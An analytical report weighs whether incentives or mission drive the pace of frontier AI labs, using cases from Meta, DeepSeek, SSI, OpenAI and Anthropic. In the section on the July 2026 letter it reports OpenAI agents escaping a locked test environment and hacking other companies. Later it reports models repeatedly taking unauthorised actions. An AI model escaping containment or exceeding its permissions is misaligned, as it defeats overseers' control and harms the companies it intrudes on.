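The size of the offers is in dispute. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a few senior people could get that much, and not as a signing bonus. Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta, called Altman's claim "fake news". The Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch's offer could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years if he received top bonuses and Meta's shares rose extraordinarily. Meta called that description "inaccurate and ridiculous". Altman had a reason to make the people who left look greedy, and Meta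 had a reason to keep its other employees from expecting as much. But nobody seriously disputes that some packages were worth hundreds of millions.

The new unit released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 52 points on its index, compared with 18 for the larger Llama 4 model, and ranked it behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta had gone from well behind the leaders to fairly close in about nine months. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes an update, Muse Spark 1.1, released in July.

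That gives some support to the view that spending more speeds up research, though Meta also spent money on chips. If 50 recruits each earned $75 million a year, the top rate and surely too high for most of them, they would cost $3.75 billion a year. Meta's capital spending in 2025 was about $72 billion, mostly on data centres and the equipment inside them. The recruits would be worth paying for if they made that equipment even 6% more useful, but the equipment itself could also explain much of the recovery. Moonshot and DeepSeek have stayed near the frontier without making such offers, so Meta probably didn't need to make them to catch up, though the offers may have helped it catch up faster.

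Many of Meta's recruits didn't stay. Some returned to OpenAI within weeks, and the researcher with the reported billion-dollar package left in September 2026. Someone who joined Meta for money could also have left for money, since Axios reports that some researchers wanted shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. The departures therefore don't establish that pay can't replace belief.

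### DeepSeek before and after outside funding

DeepSeek had the opposite arrangement, with a clear aim and almost no commercial pressure. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded the lab with his hedge fund fortune. According to *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026), he controlled nearly the whole company and spent years refusing outside money. If labs are fast because investors demand growth, DeepSeek should have made slow progress until it took outside investment. If a clear aim is enough to make a lab fast, DeepSeek should have worked at about the same speed before and after, provided it could pay for chips.

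DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed American labs in January 2025. In April 2026 CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek achieved that while paying less than its American rivals and working under American restrictions on the best chips. A lab evidently doesn't need pressure from investors to stay within a year of the leaders. DeepSeek still faced other pressure, since Alibaba, Moonshot and ByteDance were competing for the same researchers.

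Yang, Liu and Osawa, in *Anthropic's Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising*, attribute DeepSeek's change of mind about outside money to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release. DeepSeek first planned to raise only about $300 million, mainly to put a price on employees' share options, according to crossingriver, in *DeepSeek's Reported US$7–10 Billion Funding Round*. Options do little to keep staff if nobody knows what they are worth, so even a lab with no outside investors had begun to feel pressure to offer equity that its staff could value.

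DeepSeek was reportedly valued at $10 billion in mid-April and at $45–50 billion by 6 May. In June it raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including about 20 billion from Liang, according to Jiang and Chen in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip*. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* explains that most other investors put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and no right to sell for five years. Only China's state AI fund kept its voting rights. Liang told investors that DeepSeek would do anything that made its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else.

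The money gave DeepSeek more to spend without giving most investors any power over the company. Liang showed this in July, when he suspended a second round just before some investors expected to sign, partly because he was annoyed that remarks attributed to him at an earlier investor meeting had spread online, according to Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. The investors came back, and by the end of October the round had raised 105.5 billion yuan, about $15.8 billion, at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光*. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) reports that DeepSeek planned to spend the money on training, computing power and recruitment.

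DeepSeek's use of its chips also fits its stated aim. In September Liang told investors that increasing revenue was not a priority and that more than 70% of the company's computing power went to training new models, according to 张's *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元*, which relays a report by The Information. Its revenue was just over $1 billion a year, so the two rounds brought in as much as about 23 years of sales at that rate. In August it had raised its prices to between 2.3 and 4.5 times their previous level. A company trying to win market share would be unlikely to do that, but one that wanted to keep chips for research or increase its profits might.

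Commercial pressure on DeepSeek appears to be growing. Fan and Li report that the company had begun preparing to list its shares and might file before the end of 2026, and that the first round more than doubled Liang's fortune, to $36 billion. His promise to put research first was also a sales pitch to people buying shares in a research company. It is still unclear whether the new money has made DeepSeek faster, because chips ordered with it will take months to arrive and longer to produce a model. If the eight-month gap does shrink, more chips would be a better explanation than pressure from investors, most of whom can't vote or sell.

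### Safe Superintelligence and the absence of a product

In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. He went further than Liang, whose company DeepSeek sells access to its models, by planning to sell nothing until SSI had built a safe superintelligence. Fortune (2024) reported that the founders promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles". SSI should have fallen behind if labs need customers and launches to stay fast, or made discoveries that the larger labs missed if belief and good researchers are enough.

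Nobody outside SSI can tell which happened. The company had released no model, product or paper by 25 November 2026, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported rumours, started by investors, of a launch in August, but no launch followed. The only evidence of progress comes from people with an interest in it. Nvidia invested in July 2026 after seeing some of SSI's secret research, and said that SSI had reached significant milestones. Nvidia also makes the chips that SSI will use, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

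SSI had financial incentives even without a product. Investors valued it at $5 billion in September 2024 and $32 billion in April 2025, so its early employees became much richer on paper. It has raised about $8 billion by FutureSearch's count, or around $160 million for each of its roughly 50 employees. Meta reportedly tried to buy the company in 2025 and, when that failed, hired its chief executive, Gross.

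Sutskever's view of research also makes SSI an imperfect test. In a November 2025 interview he said that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that AI was returning to an age of research, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026). A small lab with good ideas and modest computing power should do well in such an age. Eight months later he accepted a deal that would raise SSI's computing power about tenfold. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," he told Bloomberg. He may have planned this order all along, but SSI still needed an enormous amount of money, even though it could go two years without customers. He has also softened his position on products, and now says that even a lab aiming straight at superintelligence would release it gradually.

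### OpenAI's staff and the November 2023 crisis

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within three days, most of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 eventually signed, and Altman returned within five days of his dismissal.

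The staff had a lot of money at stake. They were about to sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times what investors had paid earlier that year. Investors would have been unlikely to pay that much for shares in a company that had lost its chief executive and much of its staff.

The letter could therefore have been an attempt to save the sale, or an act of loyalty to the work by people who thought that Altman and their colleagues had the best chance of building AGI and were ready to continue elsewhere. Both explanations predict that nearly everyone would sign, so the number of signatures isn't evidence for one over the other.

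Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, said publicly that the company would match the pay of anyone who moved. If employees believed him, they were not offering to give up much. Business Insider later reported that many of them had no wish to work at Microsoft and that some had felt pressure to sign, so some may have signed the threat to leave without expecting to carry it out.

However, OpenAI had roughly doubled its staff during 2023, so many signers had been there for less than a year and probably had few shares they could sell. The pending sale therefore does not explain their signatures well. They did have unvested shares, which would have been worth much less if the company had collapsed. They may also have followed their colleagues, since the board explained so little that staff had little else to base a decision on.

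Globes describes the dispute as ideological, with Sutskever trying to limit the models for safety and Altman wanting a profit-oriented company. But Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed as interim chief executive, wrote that the board had not dismissed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Sutskever later testified that he had written the board a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He came to regret the dismissal and signed the employees' letter himself.

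Two months before his appointment, Shear had argued publicly that if AI development was moving at a speed of 10, it should slow to "1-2". Any employee who put caution first now had a leader who agreed, but almost none of the staff took his side. They may have been motivated by their shares, their wish to build AGI or their trust in Altman, but probably not by a wish to slow down.

### The promise of computing power for safety

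In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out within four years how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date. If OpenAI was willing to make sacrifices for the safety part of its mission, the team should have got that computing power even when chips were scarce.

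Leike resigned in May 2024, just after Sutskever. He wrote that his team had struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then broke up the team. Fortune reported the same month, citing several people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

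The promise was less generous than it sounded because it covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, not 20% of whatever it had later. If that computing power tripled each year, in line with Epoch AI's recent estimate of OpenAI's spending, keeping the promise would have taken under 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two. The team kept asking for the chips, which suggests it could have used them well despite its small size.

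This is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI's concern for safety did not determine how it allocated its chips, but much weaker evidence that money did. Leike blamed products, though researchers training more capable models also wanted the chips, and would have wanted them even if the company had no customers.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a stronger promise than OpenAI, and it concerned the speed of development. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original clause, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Version 3.0, published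 on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment.

The promise was written for the situation in which keeping it became expensive, so Anthropic would be expected to keep it then if a wish for safety set the company's pace. If competition and money set the pace, Anthropic would be expected to drop the promise once it seemed likely to constrain the company. Anthropic acted even earlier, writing that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

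Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- **Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they were dangerous. Slower laboratory trials gave ambiguous results too, and stronger models were available by the time they ended.
- **Governments had not acted.** Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to require the same safeguards. American policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth instead.
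- **One company might be unable to meet the highest standards.** Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which called its own top level of security against theft by foreign states "currently not possible".

Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It cited competition more directly when it told Business Insider that the decision to narrow its pledge reflected "heightened competition" (reported by Firstpost), and an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (reported by Semafor).

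Ambiguous test results are a poor reason to drop a pause. Uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous usually calls for more caution, and Anthropic had itself responded to that uncertainty by adding safeguards early. Standards that are impossible to meet are a better reason, because a company may wait years for a safeguard nobody can build, but a reader of the original policy would have expected that wait.

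Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It requires Anthropic to publish nonbinding safety goals and to report on risks every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some circumstances. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. TIME reported that Anthropic would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. That condition may rarely be met in a race as close as the one between OpenAI and Anthropic, because either company can say it is not clearly ahead.

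Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them conclude that no lab's safety promises are worth anything, and many now expect Anthropic to make some effort, but not enough to interfere much with its business. Anthropic replies that it could have kept the old promise in name by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, and that it chose to be open instead. That is a fair point about honesty, but it does not answer the complaint that the promise failed.

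The timing supports the critics. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had raised $30 billion from investors who did not expect it to pause development. Yet in the same week it refused to drop its limits on military uses of Claude, which put a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million at risk. It seems to have been willing to lose revenue for a principle but unwilling to fall behind other leading AI developers.

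Anthropic's founders would say that dropping the promise to pause was consistent with the company's aims, because they think a careful lab can do good only while it is among the leaders. On that view, a lab that cared only about safety would have dropped the promise too. So although competition led Anthropic to abandon a commitment to slow down, we can't tell from this case whether it feared losing money or influence. Dropping the promise also can't have sped up research much by itself, since Anthropic had never publicly invoked the pause.

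### The employees' letter of July 2026

Five months later, people at several labs asked for a way to slow down together. On 21 July OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of frontier companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, counted 1,324 signers, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Sutskever.

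The letter asked for preparations that would let governments and companies slow down later and check that everyone else had too. As Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

IFP, an American think tank, examined the three claims behind the letter. It found empirical support for the claim that labs are close to automating their research, although Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration in capability as of August. The other claims, that automation would be dangerous and that the option to pace it would help, are supported more by argument than by measurement. IFP noted that "pacing" could mean many things, and proposed setting thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research and encouraging a lab that crosses one to move chips and staff into safety work or serving customers.

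That version might not cost the labs much. Chips earn money immediately when they serve customers, but not when they run experiments. If a rule made every lab move some of its chips from experiments to serving customers, profits could rise for a while. A lab that cared only about money might accept such a rule if its rivals had to as well.

The signers gave up very little. They kept their jobs and shares, and they had little reason to fear their managers because senior executives had also signed, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A slowdown could have reduced the value of their shares, but no single signature made one much more likely. Suppose an employee with $10 million of shares thought that a slowdown would cut their value by 30%, and that one more signature raised the chance of a slowdown by one in ten thousand. Signing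 would cost that employee $300 on average.

Daniel Kokotajlo took a much larger risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth by refusing. OpenAI later let him keep the equity. His refusal is good evidence of what he cared about, unlike a signature on the letter.

The letter also drew a smaller share of staff than the one from 2023, which more than 90% of OpenAI's staff signed to bring Altman back. Anthropic and OpenAI together employed about 9,000 people, so even if every signer had worked at one of them, fewer than 15% of their combined staff would have signed. The comparison is rough, because in 2023 OpenAI's survival was in question and everyone had to take a position within days.

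Most signers could not have slowed their own lab much. If an engineer had resigned in protest, a colleague or a coding agent would have taken over the work. Amodei, Pachocki and Sutskever had more influence because they help decide what their labs do. The letter's explanation, as Notebookcheck summarises it, was that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down first. Gan's model partly supports this, since one lab's restraint achieved only about a quarter of what a common rule would. That is still some effect, but the leaders who signed did not offer to slow down first.

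Two months later, in September, OpenAI did hold back on its own. After reports that its models had repeatedly taken unauthorised actions, Altman announced a halt to the training of some models. *No OpenAI IPO Until the AI Stops Going Rogue* (McKay, 2026) reports that OpenAI then cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and that Altman said the company would not go public until it could make confident claims about safety. So one lab could hold back alone, at least for a few weeks. OpenAI may not have given up much, because Altman had already ruled out a listing before 2027 and holding back the model also made commercial sense.

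The table shows how far each case favours incentives, including pressure from rivals, or the aim of building transformative AI. It covers any caution that a lab or its staff said they wanted separately, because the incentives and the aim both often outweighed it.

| Case | Which explanation it favours | How strongly | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's recruitment drive, 2025–26 | Incentives, for catching up rather than leading | Moderately | Meta also spent far more on chips than on recruits |
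| DeepSeek before outside funding | The aim | Moderately | Liang's own fortune took the place of investors |
| DeepSeek after outside funding | Neither so far | Not at all | The new chips have had no time to produce results |
| Safe Superintelligence | Neither so far | Not at all | It has released nothing, and its staff hold valuable shares |
| OpenAI's staff in November 2023 | Either one, over caution | Weakly between the two, fairly strongly against caution | Staff may have followed colleagues or feared a collapse |
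| Computing power for superalignment | Either one, over caution | Weakly for incentives, fairly strongly against caution | The chips may have gone to research rather than products |
| Anthropic's pause commitment | Incentives, mainly competition | Moderately | Its founders think safety depends on staying at the frontier |
| The July 2026 letter | Incentives, since nobody offered to slow down first | Weakly | Most signers had no power to slow their lab |
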